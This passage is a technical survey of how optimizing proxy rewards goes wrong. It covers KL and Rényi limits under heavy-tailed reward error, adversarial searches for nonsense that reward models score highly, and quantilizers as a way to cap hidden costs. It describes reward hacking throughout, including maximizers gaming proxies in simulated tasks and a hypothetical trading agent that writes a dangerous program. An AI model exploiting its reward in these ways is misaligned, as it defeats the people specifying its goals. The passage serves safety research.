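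$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac12\, d(S,T) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The distance $d(S,T)$ is twice the largest change, between the domains, in how often any two classifiers in $H$ disagree.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the classifier that achieves the minimum in $\lambda$. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so its error is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement. By the definition of the distance, that rate is at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$ higher in the target domain than in the source. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

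The designers can estimate the distance without labels by mixing inputs from the two domains and training a classifier to tell which domain each came from. The better the classifier does, the further apart the domains are. Ben-David and colleagues prove that such estimates converge if the class of classifiers is not too complex, and add a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. No such method exists for general measures like total variation distance, which allow for differences on arbitrary sets of inputs.

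Unlike the other terms, the last term, $\lambda$, depends on the correct labels in the target domain. Suppose a company judges answers by length and approves those over 100 words. In the base distribution, half of the answers are that long, and people like only those. The company then trains a model to win approval. The new answers have the same distribution of lengths, but 60% of the long ones are padding that people dislike. The source error is zero, and the distance is also zero because no rule based on length can tell the old answers from the new. The error rate in the new domain is 30%. No other length cut-off has a lower combined error across the two domains, so $\lambda$ is 0.3 and accounts for all of the error in the new domain.

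The company cannot tell the two cases apart by collecting more unlabelled lengths from the new model, because the lengths would look the same if people liked every long answer. Recording more features would help if they revealed the padding, but the same problem would remain for anything left unrecorded.

In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the correct labels in the target domain are the source labels reversed. They acknowledge that $\lambda$ is unknown and leave it out of their experiments, reasoning that one classifier can often do well in both domains. They trained classifiers partly on reviews of other products to decide whether Amazon reviews of clothing were positive. Books and DVDs were further from clothing than electronics and kitchen appliances were, and more distant sources led to more errors, as the bound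 suggests.

A small $\lambda$ is a plausible assumption for reviews, since people praise shoes and toasters in similar words and nobody is choosing the reviews to fool the classifier. It is much less plausible when an optimizer is searching for outputs that score well, because the search favours outputs whose high scores disagree with the correct label.

Labels from the new domain reduce the problem. If training gives target labels a weight of $\alpha$ and source labels a weight of $1-\alpha$, Blitzer and colleagues' bound multiplies both the distance and $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha$. With the distance they measured between DVDs and clothing, once about 3,130 labelled target reviews are available, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source data, however plentiful it is.

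### How heavy tails defeat a KL limit

Even if the error of each outcome stays fixed, the KL ceiling depends on the assumption about tails. Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if $e^{kt}\Pr(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $k>0$, which means the chance of a large value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For such a distribution, the exponential average in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is infinite for every $k>0$, so the inequality sets no limit.

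They prove that no better argument could rescue the KL limit. For any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite mean, there are distributions with a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To build one, pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the chance of exceeding it to $c/t$, leaving relative probabilities the same on each side. The mean rises by about $c$ or more, because a chance of $c/t$ multiplies values larger than $t$. The KL cost is at most about

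$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr_q(X>t)}.$$

If the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the required shift in behaviour goes to zero as the threshold rises. If the error is normal, the logarithm grows like $t^2/2$, so the required shift increases.

Suppose the error follows a Pareto distribution, exceeding $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t\ge 1$. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion and average 15,000. Raising their probability to one in a thousand therefore adds about 15 to the mean error. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the original is about $0.001\times\log 10^9 - 0.001$, or 0.02 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The chi-squared divergence is about $(10^{-3})^2/10^{-12}$, or one million.

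| Threshold | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Added mean error | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-1}$ | 14.9 | 1.06 | $10^4$ |
| 10,000 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-3}$ | 15.0 | 0.020 | $10^6$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-5}$ | 15.0 | 0.00029 | $10^8$ |

If the error were sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.87$, a KL divergence of 0.02 could raise its mean by at most 0.17, but here the mean rises by 15. If the error were standard normal, making it exceed 10,000 with probability 0.001 would require a KL divergence of about 50,000 nats.

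The chi-squared ceiling still applies, but in the middle row it is 866, far above the actual growth. For a tail of $t^{-2}$ it would give no finite limit, because the variance is infinite. The density-ratio cap would still apply, since the mean is finite.

The same construction works for language models. The finished text determines the reward, and a policy only adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole texts according to their reward, then set each next-token probability to match the reweighted texts. The resulting policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward, and its KL divergence per token is no larger than the divergence between the reweighted and original distributions of texts.

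The effect on the true objective depends on where the heavy tail comes from. If the true objective has light tails, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality bounds changes in its average in both directions, so a tiny KL divergence keeps that average close to the base level. Proxy reward can then grow without limit and bring no true gain, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, but it does little damage. The outcome can be worse if the true objective has a heavy lower tail because of rare disasters that the proxy misses. The error then has a heavy tail too, and the true average can fall without limit with almost no KL divergence.

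Heavy tails also cause problems without a KL penalty. Suppose an agent picks at random from all outcomes whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, and that error and true score are independent. Under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true score returns to its base level as the threshold rises. An outcome can pass a high threshold because of a large error or a high true score. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme true scores, nearly every outcome that passes does so because of error.

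This helps to explain El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result that the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative among the top scorers. In the Pareto example, errors above any level $s$ average $1.5s$. An outcome with a true score of $v$ needs an error above $t-v$ to pass a threshold of $t$. If true scores stay well below the threshold, the average proxy score of those that pass is

$$v + 1.5\,(t-v) = 1.5\,t - 0.5\,v,$$

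which falls as the true score rises. Outcomes with low true scores need larger errors to pass, and with a power-law tail, larger errors overshoot by more. An exponential tail is the dividing line: the average overshoot is the same at every level, and the correlation among those that pass is zero.

### Light tails and independence

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average true score grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

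To see why, let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty. The optimal policy multiplies the base probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the factor for the error does not affect the distribution of the true score. The policy therefore reaches the same average true score as one that optimized the true objective with the same $\beta$, but its KL divergence is higher because it also selects for error. For arbitrarily small $\beta$, an optimal policy exists only if the tails shrink faster than any exponential.

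Independence is a strong assumption, but without it, light tails and a proxy that is right on average at every true score are not enough. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true score is standard normal and the proxy is exact except when the true score lies between −1 and 1. In that band, the proxy adds normal noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest proxy scores come almost entirely from this band, because noise with twice the standard deviation of the true score produces extremes more often. The average true score of the selected outcomes therefore stops growing. Kwa and colleagues put its limit at 0, but it should be 1, because outcomes near the top of the band need the least noise to be selected.

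Dependence of this kind probably explains why real systems get worse under continued optimization. Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall as optimization continued, which cannot happen in the limit if the error is both light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that text exploiting a reward model's errors also tends to have features people dislike. A light tail therefore limits how much the error can grow for a given KL divergence, but does not ensure that the proxy gain exceeds that growth.

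### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one from the OpenAssistant project built on the small language model Pythia 1.4B. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Rewards were approximately normally distributed for the Pythia-based model on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's text. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution has. The test on Llama's text is more relevant because nobody would use random tokens as a base policy.

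Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best had a reward of only 2.2, against an average of 0.3, and Llama would produce it with probability about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean reward by only about 0.02. In the Pareto example, by contrast, a divergence of 0.02 nats gave a gain of 15.

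These tests measured rewards, whereas the theorems concern errors. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error but does not prove it, since heavy tails in the error and the true objective could cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely. They also acknowledge that their search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, and that independence probably fails in practice. The theorem on heavy tails shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist, not that training will find them.

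A reward model with a limited input length has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards are bounded and cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. This gives little protection, because the KL ceiling for an error that never exceeds $M$ in size is $M\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and $M$ can be large. If $M$ is 100,000, a divergence of 0.02 nats still allows the mean error to grow by about 20,000. Designers could clip the reward to a narrow range, but this causes other errors if large values matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

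The reward models in those tests are now old. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that widely used open models still often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To study heavy tails, they therefore had to create them. They raised a small reward model's scores to a high power while keeping their signs, which preserves every ranking but exaggerates the extremes, and trained a language model on the result. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The collapse did not occur with penalties based on the Rényi divergence of order $a$,

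$$D_a(p\,\|\,q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\log \sum_x q(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{a}.$$

This family connects all three ceilings. As $a$ approaches 1 it becomes the KL divergence, at $a=2$ it equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$, and as $a$ goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any $a>1$, bounding $D_a$ bounds the mean reward if the chance of the reward exceeding $t$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, up to scale, for some $\theta>0$. This condition allows heavy tails when $\theta<1$, but not power laws such as the Pareto distribution. The bound is also loose, since it allows the mean reward to grow somewhat even at zero divergence.

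In a second experiment, heavy tails arose without any change to the scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model from 2025, by searching for token sequences that it rates highly even if they are nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than normal. As training went on, the Skywork score kept rising, while the score from an independent reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 thinned the tail, and both scores levelled off. Both experiments used another reward model rather than people to judge quality, so quality may still decline when that model's score levels off.

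This result is consistent with the earlier finding of light tails, because the tail of a reward distribution depends on both the reward model and the inputs, and the attack changed the inputs. The theorem on heavy tails concerns the base distribution, so rewards under an attacking policy do not directly test its condition. They do show that some nonsense scores highly and that a KL penalty did not stop the search from finding it.

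Hsu and colleagues estimated tails for 500 prompts, using 1,024 answers to each, and found a wide range from light to heavy. However, they scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many answers score close to 1. Having many answers near the top may make a reward model's errors there more important, but this is different from a tail in which rare errors are enormous, so their estimates cannot settle whether KL limits are safe. They do suggest that a single tail estimate for a whole reward model would miss large differences between prompts.

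Reward models are usually trained on data that record which of two answers people prefer, but not by how much. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, the gap between the learned reward and the true one can therefore grow without limit even if the training loss is perfect. To use any of the ceilings, a designer has to get the average cost, the standard deviation or the tail from somewhere else, such as a sample of outcomes that people have carefully judged.

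Such a sample is least informative about tails. Suppose a reward model's errors are normal except on one string of text, which the base policy writes once in a billion times and the model overrates by 10,000. A test on 30,000 samples would almost certainly not include the string, so the errors would appear light-tailed. If an optimizer finds the string and writes it once in a thousand times, the mean error rises by 10, while the KL divergence from the base policy is about 0.013 nats. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a much larger KL divergence, about 5.9 nats, but it makes the string at most a thousand times as likely, so the string adds at most 0.01 to the mean error.

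## How quantilizers limit hidden cost

For a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed a decision rule that caps the density ratio. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the actions in a base distribution by their proxy scores and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. MIRI's *New paper* describes the result as a compromise between a human and a maximizer when the base distribution reflects how people act. With $q=1$, the rule is plain imitation. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes maximization restricted to actions that the base distribution can produce.

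Suppose a charity asks a computer to choose one of ten fundraising campaigns. Its staff would pick each campaign equally often. The campaigns raise £1,000, £2,000 and so on up to £10,000, and the proxy is the money raised. The top campaign misleads donors, who later withdraw £20,000 of support, but nobody has noticed this. The other nine have no hidden cost. The table gives averages in thousands of pounds.

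| $q$ | Picks from | Proxy | Hidden cost | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all ten | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | top six | 7.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.3 | top three | 9.0 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | top one | 10.0 | 20.0 | −10.0 |

At $q=0.6$ the quantilizer does better than both the staff and the maximizer. If the cut falls in the middle of an action, that action gets the remaining probability. With $q=0.25$, for example, the top two campaigns each have probability 0.4 and the third has 0.2. The quantilizer never runs an eleventh campaign that no member of staff would choose, however much money that campaign would raise.

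### The cost bound and its converse

Write $b(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $P(a)$ for its probability under the agent's rule. A quantilizer never makes an action more than $1/q$ times as likely, so by the density-ratio bound, any hidden cost $c(a)$ that is never negative satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_b[c].$$

In the charity example the cost reaches the bound in every row, because all of it lies in the top campaign.

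The same bound applies to the probability of any event. A common objection to agents that settle for a good enough result is that they might meet that standard by building a maximizer to do the work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will avoid this plan if it has very low probability under the base distribution. If one plan in a million from the base distribution hands the job to a maximizer, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000.

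Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee has a higher average proxy score. Suppose a rule keeps the average hidden cost within $1/q$ times its base value for every cost function. This must hold when one action $a^*$ has a cost of $1/b(a^*)$ and all others have zero cost. The average cost is then 1 under the base distribution and $P(a^*)/b(a^*)$ under the rule, so this ratio cannot exceed $1/q$. Since $a^*$ could be any action, the same cap applies to every action. A quantilizer achieves the highest average proxy score under this cap because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

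A reader commenting on *Explained simply*, an introductory post about quantilizers, suggests picking an action between the 85th and 95th percentiles instead of from the top tenth, since the most extreme actions may be the worst. That band also covers a tenth of the base distribution, so the worst-case cost is still 10 times the base cost, and the average proxy score is lower. Skipping the top makes sense only if the designers have reason to think the hidden cost is concentrated there.

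Many learning methods combine optimization with imitation by adding a bonus for resembling the demonstrations. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that such methods can settle on a single action. If actions are continuous, each one has zero probability under the base distribution, so the density ratio is infinite and the hidden cost has no limit.

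### An adversary who chooses the errors

Taylor reached the same rule by a different argument. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy's average error is bounded, with $\mathbb{E}_b|U-V|\le k$. The agent chooses $P$, and then an adversary chooses the true objective $V$ within that bound to minimize the agent's score.

The adversary never sets $V$ above $U$ anywhere, because that would use up some of the permitted error and help the agent. Each unit of average error does the most damage on the action whose probability has risen by the largest factor, so the adversary puts all of the error there. The agent's guaranteed score is therefore

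$$\mathbb{E}_P[U] - k\,\max_a\frac{P(a)}{b(a)}.$$

Among all rules whose largest ratio is $1/q$, the quantilizer has the highest proxy score, so the best rule is a quantilizer for some $q$. In the charity example, $k$ is 2, and the last column of the table is the guaranteed score because the adversary would choose the misleading campaign. The guaranteed score is highest at $q=0.6$.

The best $q$ keeps the actions whose proxy scores exceed the guarantee it gives. Here the guarantee is 4.2, so it keeps the campaigns that raise 5 or more and excludes the one that raises 4. If $k$ were 6, no $q$ would guarantee a positive result, and the charity should run no campaign.

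### When the unseen part can be good

Carey considers the case where the proxy can also understate the true objective. In a *robust reward problem*, the true objective is $V = U + I$, where $I$ is an implicit reward that the agent cannot see. The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that $\mathbb{E}_b[I]\ge -k$. This assumes that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will show it in the demonstrations. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how far $I$ can rise above or fall below zero.

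| Implicit reward | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true score |
|---|---|---|
| Never above $L$ | Quantilizing, with a suitable $q$ | $\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \dfrac{k}{q} - \dfrac{(1-q)L}{q}$ |
| Never below $-L$ | Maximizing or imitating | The larger of $\max U - L$ and $\mathbb{E}_b[U]-k$ |
| No limit | Imitating | $\mathbb{E}_b[U]-k$ |

Taylor's setting is the top row with $L=0$. If the charity's campaigns could also have hidden benefits of up to £1,000, the best $q$ would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and the guarantee would fall from about £4,200 to £3,750. The extra term is needed because those benefits could cancel out large hidden losses in the staff's average, and a quantilizer might select more of the losses.

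Suppose instead that each campaign's hidden loss is at most £5,000 but hidden benefits have no limit. Maximizing guarantees £5,000 and imitating the staff guarantees £3,500. A quantilizer with $q=0.6$ guarantees only £2,500, because all six campaigns it uses could have the full hidden loss while the four it drops have hidden benefits that keep the staff's average adequate. Those four might be thank-you letters and school visits, which raise little money now but keep donors loyal.

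If hidden benefits and hidden losses are both unlimited, any agent that departs from imitating the staff can suffer unlimited loss. An adversary can assign a huge hidden benefit to an action that the agent takes less often than the staff do, and a hidden loss to one that it takes more often, sized to keep the staff's average the same. The agent's average then falls by as much as the adversary chooses.

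The main question about quantilizers is therefore how often the top row applies. It plausibly applies to a narrow task where the instructions and demonstrations cover everything important and ordinary actions do not bring large unseen benefits. It much less plausibly applies to an agent with wide powers. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, small choices may have enormous later consequences, and the good and bad consequences may cancel out in human behaviour. A quantilizer could keep the bad consequences and lose the good ones.

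### Carey's three environments

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments by changing the reward that the agent received.

- In Mountain Car-RR, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right at each moment.
- In Hopper-RR, a one-legged robot has to stay up and travel forward, but the proxy is its average forward lean. Among human players, leaning goes with good performance.
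- In Video Pinball-RR, the proxy is the game's score. The true objective subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and score indefinitely.

The demonstrations were 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded human attempts, respectively. To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by proxy score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction, which was as small as 1%. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

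The maximizers all exploited the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers had higher true scores than the maximizers in all three environments. In Hopper-RR, the 1% quantilizer was also substantially better than imitation, but quantilizers with larger fractions were not. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, although Carey claims in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks.

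Pinball is the only one of the three with a guarantee, because its implicit reward is never above zero, so theory would predict the best result there. But the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and these networks only approximated one from a limited number of recordings. In pinball, the proxy score did not clearly rise as $q$ fell, so the networks were failing to reproduce the better games, and the experiment provides little evidence about hidden cost. The networks had very little to learn from, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games.

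### Sequences of choices

A quantilizer can treat a whole plan as one action, or it can quantilize each step separately. The second option is much easier to build but has a far weaker guarantee. If each step may become 10 times as likely, a sequence of 100 steps may become $10^{100}$ times as likely. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, similarly points out that a chain of 100 actions at the 99th percentile is not a plan at the 99th percentile and can quickly leave the base distribution.

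Two steps are enough to show the difference. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 twice and earns that amount each time, and the base distribution is uniform. Quantilizing each choice with $q=1/8$ gives two random numbers above 0.875, which add up to 1.875 on average. These pairs are 64 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the pair as a whole with the same $q$ gives a random pair that adds up to at least 1.5. The average total is lower, at 1.67, but no pair is more than 8 times as likely as under the base distribution.

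Quantilizing each step separately is safe if the hidden cost is the sum of a separate cost for each step. Each step's cost then grows by a factor of at most $1/q$, and so does the total. Taylor constructed a case where this assumption fails badly, because the hidden cost comes from the whole sequence of actions and not from any single one. A trading agent buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin flip, so quantilizing can at most double the probability of either choice. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the recording as a program. By choosing its trades, the agent could write any program it liked, including a dangerous AI.

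Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but makes ambitious plans hard to reach. If a good result requires 100 excellent steps and people choose each one with probability 1/10, the sequence has a base probability of $10^{-100}$. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans will hardly ever produce it unless $q$ is about that small, which makes the guarantee worthless.

### Limiting time in each state

Vanessa Kosoy's version of 2018, which LessWrong's *Quantilization* lists in its index of posts on the subject, takes a middle course. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden cost is an unknown penalty on each state, which is never negative and adds up over time with the usual discounting. Only the occupancy measure then matters. Writing $\mu_\pi(s)$ for the share of time that a policy $\pi$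 spends in state $s$, and $\pi_0$ for the base policy, Kosoy's *quantilal* policy is the one that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu_\pi}[U(s)] - k\,\max_s\frac{\mu_\pi(s)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s)},$$

where $k$ is the average hidden penalty under the base policy. As before, the adversary puts the whole penalty where the ratio is largest.

Suppose human drivers block the highway ramp 1% of the time, and average speed overstates the true objective by 0.5 km/h on average. If a policy blocks the ramp 10% of the time and raises the average speed from 50 to 54 km/h, the largest ratio of its action probabilities to those of human drivers is 10. The overstatement could then be as large as $10 \times 0.5 = 5$ km/h, so the policy's guaranteed score is $54 - 5 = 49$. Driving like people guarantees 49.5, so blocking the ramp more often is not worthwhile.

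If people spend 1% of their time in a state, its ratio can never exceed 100, however long the agent runs, so the guarantee does not collapse as it does for long sequences. This depends on what the state includes. In the trading program, the rule misses the danger if the state records only the latest trade, but not if the state includes the whole recording. The dangerous recording then has a tiny share under the base policy, so the rule heavily penalizes reaching it.

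An agent that has to move between states cannot produce every distribution over them, so a quantilal policy is no longer a random pick from a top fraction. It usually has to act at random, unlike an ordinary optimal policy, and it depends on where the agent starts. But with geometric discounting it needs no memory, and Kosoy proved that an algorithm can find it in polynomial time. Finding a quantilal policy is therefore not fundamentally harder than maximizing, at least when the designers know how the environment works.

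In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) assume a limit on how many states have false rewards, rather than on their average cost. Some such assumption is necessary because, for any true reward between 0 and 1, the reverse reward is also possible, and some pattern of corruption makes the two look identical to the agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, every agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half as large as the worst agent's.

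Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. Suppose at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states is corrupt, and good states are plentiful enough that at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of all states has a true reward of $\delta$ or more. Setting $\delta = 1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ limits the long-run shortfall per step to

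$$1-\big(1-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states pass it, and at most one of them is corrupt, so the shortfall is at most about 0.06. Taylor's bound gives a similar figure. The average hidden cost is at most $\varepsilon$, and choosing from the top $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of states multiplies that limit by $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, to about 0.03. Accepting a reward of 0.97 loses up to another 0.03.

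Most agents cannot collect reward by standing still. Sampling from high-scoring policies does not solve the problem, because those policies may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore sample policies that draw their reward from separate groups of states. The resulting bound is much weaker, and they say the procedure is unsuitable for practical use.

They tested the simple agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. One or more goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

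| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (a standard maximizer) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning (adds randomness) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.2$ | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.5$ | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, $\delta=0.8$ | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did better than the maximizer in every case, though results varied widely between runs because an agent that settles on the corrupt tile gets almost nothing. All three thresholds select the same tiles, so an agent that followed the rule exactly would average 0.45, 0.60 and 0.72. With one goal tile and a threshold of 0.8, the agent scored only 0.05. The shortfall must come from how the agent learned, and it resembles Carey's result in pinball.

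Softmax did little better than the maximizer, although it acts at random, as the quantilizer does. Everitt and colleagues explain that if many actions lead to the corrupt state, random actions usually lead there too. Their quantilizer is protected because it samples states rather than actions, so the corrupt state counts only once, however many actions lead to it.

### Choosing q from measured error

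The guarantee does not determine which $q$ designers should use. In January 2023, Jeremy Gillen proposed calculating it from a generalization bound, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new cases of the same kind as its training data. In the simplest version, experts judge the true value of a random sample of ordinary actions the model has not seen. The sample gives an upper limit on $k$, and the adversarial argument then gives the best $q$.

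Suppose each of the charity's ten scores covers thousands of different campaigns, too many to check one by one, and no hidden cost can exceed £20,000. If a sample of 100 campaigns has an average hidden cost of £2,000, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the true average below about £4,450 with 95% confidence. The best $q$ is then 0.9, and the guarantee is about £1,100. Better knowledge of the proxy lets the agent optimize harder. With the same average in a sample of 1,000, the upper limit falls to about £2,770, which allows a $q$ of 0.7 and a guarantee of about £3,000.

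Gillen's main version replaces the single proxy score with a probability distribution $\phi$ over possible true scores for each policy. The error measure is the average of $-\log\phi$ at the true score, which is high when the true score is one that $\phi$ considered unlikely. If this average is at most $B$ on ordinary policies, and $C$ is a constant large enough to keep $-\log\phi + C$ from going negative, then a density-ratio cap of $1/q$ gives

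$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log\phi] + C \le \frac{B+C}{q}.$$

The agent chooses the rule with the best worst-case score over all true objectives that satisfy this limit. This rule is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also cuts off the top of the ranking where the estimates are too noisy. Here the agent has information about where the proxy is unreliable, which the suggestion about the 85th to 95th percentiles lacked.

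The bounds available for neural networks can be very loose. Gillen cites one that limits a digit classifier's error rate to about 16% when the actual rate is around 1.8%. A ninefold overestimate of $k$ would make an agent far too cautious. If the sample misses rare, enormous errors, as in the earlier example of the overrated string of text, the estimate of $k$ will be too low and the agent won't be cautious enough.

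One reader objected that optimality is common, because almost every way of restraining an optimizer is optimal against some set of possible errors. The usual KL penalty, for example, is optimal against an adversary whose changes to the reward obey a limit on an exponential average. A commenter on *Explained simply* made a similar point about best-of-$n$ sampling. On this view, the important question is which set of errors designers face.

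Gillen agreed, but replied that designers can measure the size of the set the proposal uses instead of guessing it. This is an advantage over choosing the strength of a KL penalty by trial and error. But measuring the set's size doesn't show that an adversary with a limited average error is a good model of how proxies fail, and Carey's results show how much depends on the choice of model. Gillen also accepted that developers would be tempted to allow a little more optimization than the calculation permits.

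*AISC team report*, a June 2023 follow-up by Gillen's team, concludes that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective does best by maximizing expected utility, without any limit. A quantilizer is useful when an agent's beliefs about the objective are wrong in ways the agent does not represent.

### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with few bits?

In 2021 a contributor to LessWrong argued that a quantilizer with $q = 2^{-n}$ is equivalent in practice to a perfect optimizer that can output only $n$ bits. Researchers had already considered controlling AI by restricting its output and found that unsatisfactory, so the contributor judged quantilizers a failure.

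If the base distribution consists of random strategies written as computer code, any strategy that takes $n$ bits to describe makes up roughly $2^{-n}$ of it. A quantilizer with $q \approx 2^{-n}$ therefore does at least as well as the best $n$-bit strategy. Conversely, a list of about $2^n$ random strategies probably contains one from the top $2^{-n}$ of the distribution, and an optimizer needs only about $n$ bits to specify which one. Both results hold to within a constant number of bits.

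A $q$ of 0.1 corresponds to 3.3 bits. A list of 10 samples has only a 65% chance of containing an action from the top tenth, and reaching 99% takes 44 samples, or about 5.5 bits. The two extra bits hardly change the proxy score, but each bit doubles the possible hidden cost. Picking the best of 44 fresh samples can make an action up to 44 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer.

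The equivalence fails entirely for hidden cost if the list is fixed in advance, as the argument allows. The optimizer always picks the same strategy from a fixed list, so an adversary who knows the list can put all the hidden cost on that strategy. A quantilizer and an optimizer with limited output can therefore have the same proxy score, but only the quantilizer has a guarantee about hidden cost.

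The comparison also depends on the base distribution. Almost all random motor commands make a coffee robot twitch on the floor, so quantilizing over them requires a tiny $q$ to get any coffee. If the base distribution imitates people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time, a $q$ of 0.25 is enough. That $q$ corresponds to two bits of optimization, and the rest comes from the human behavior being imitated.

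A comment on *Explained simply* describes how to build a quantilizer from a language model that imitates people. The model generates many answers to estimate the cut-off score for the top fraction $q$, then keeps generating until an answer passes it. This takes about $1/q$ attempts per answer, which is practical when $q$ is 0.01 but infeasible when it is one in a trillion. A very small $q$ would require training a model to produce the rare answers directly, without favouring some of them more than the cap allows. One participant in a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

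## Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer's guarantee depends on the quality of its base distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to cure cancer and could lower cancer rates by spreading some other terminal illness. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose that plan, but only if the plan is rare in the base distribution. Demski and Garrabrant therefore ask, "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" They compare a trusted distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. A random pick is probably safe even if nobody can vouch for any single apple, but somebody has to know that most of the apples are good.

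### What the base has to provide

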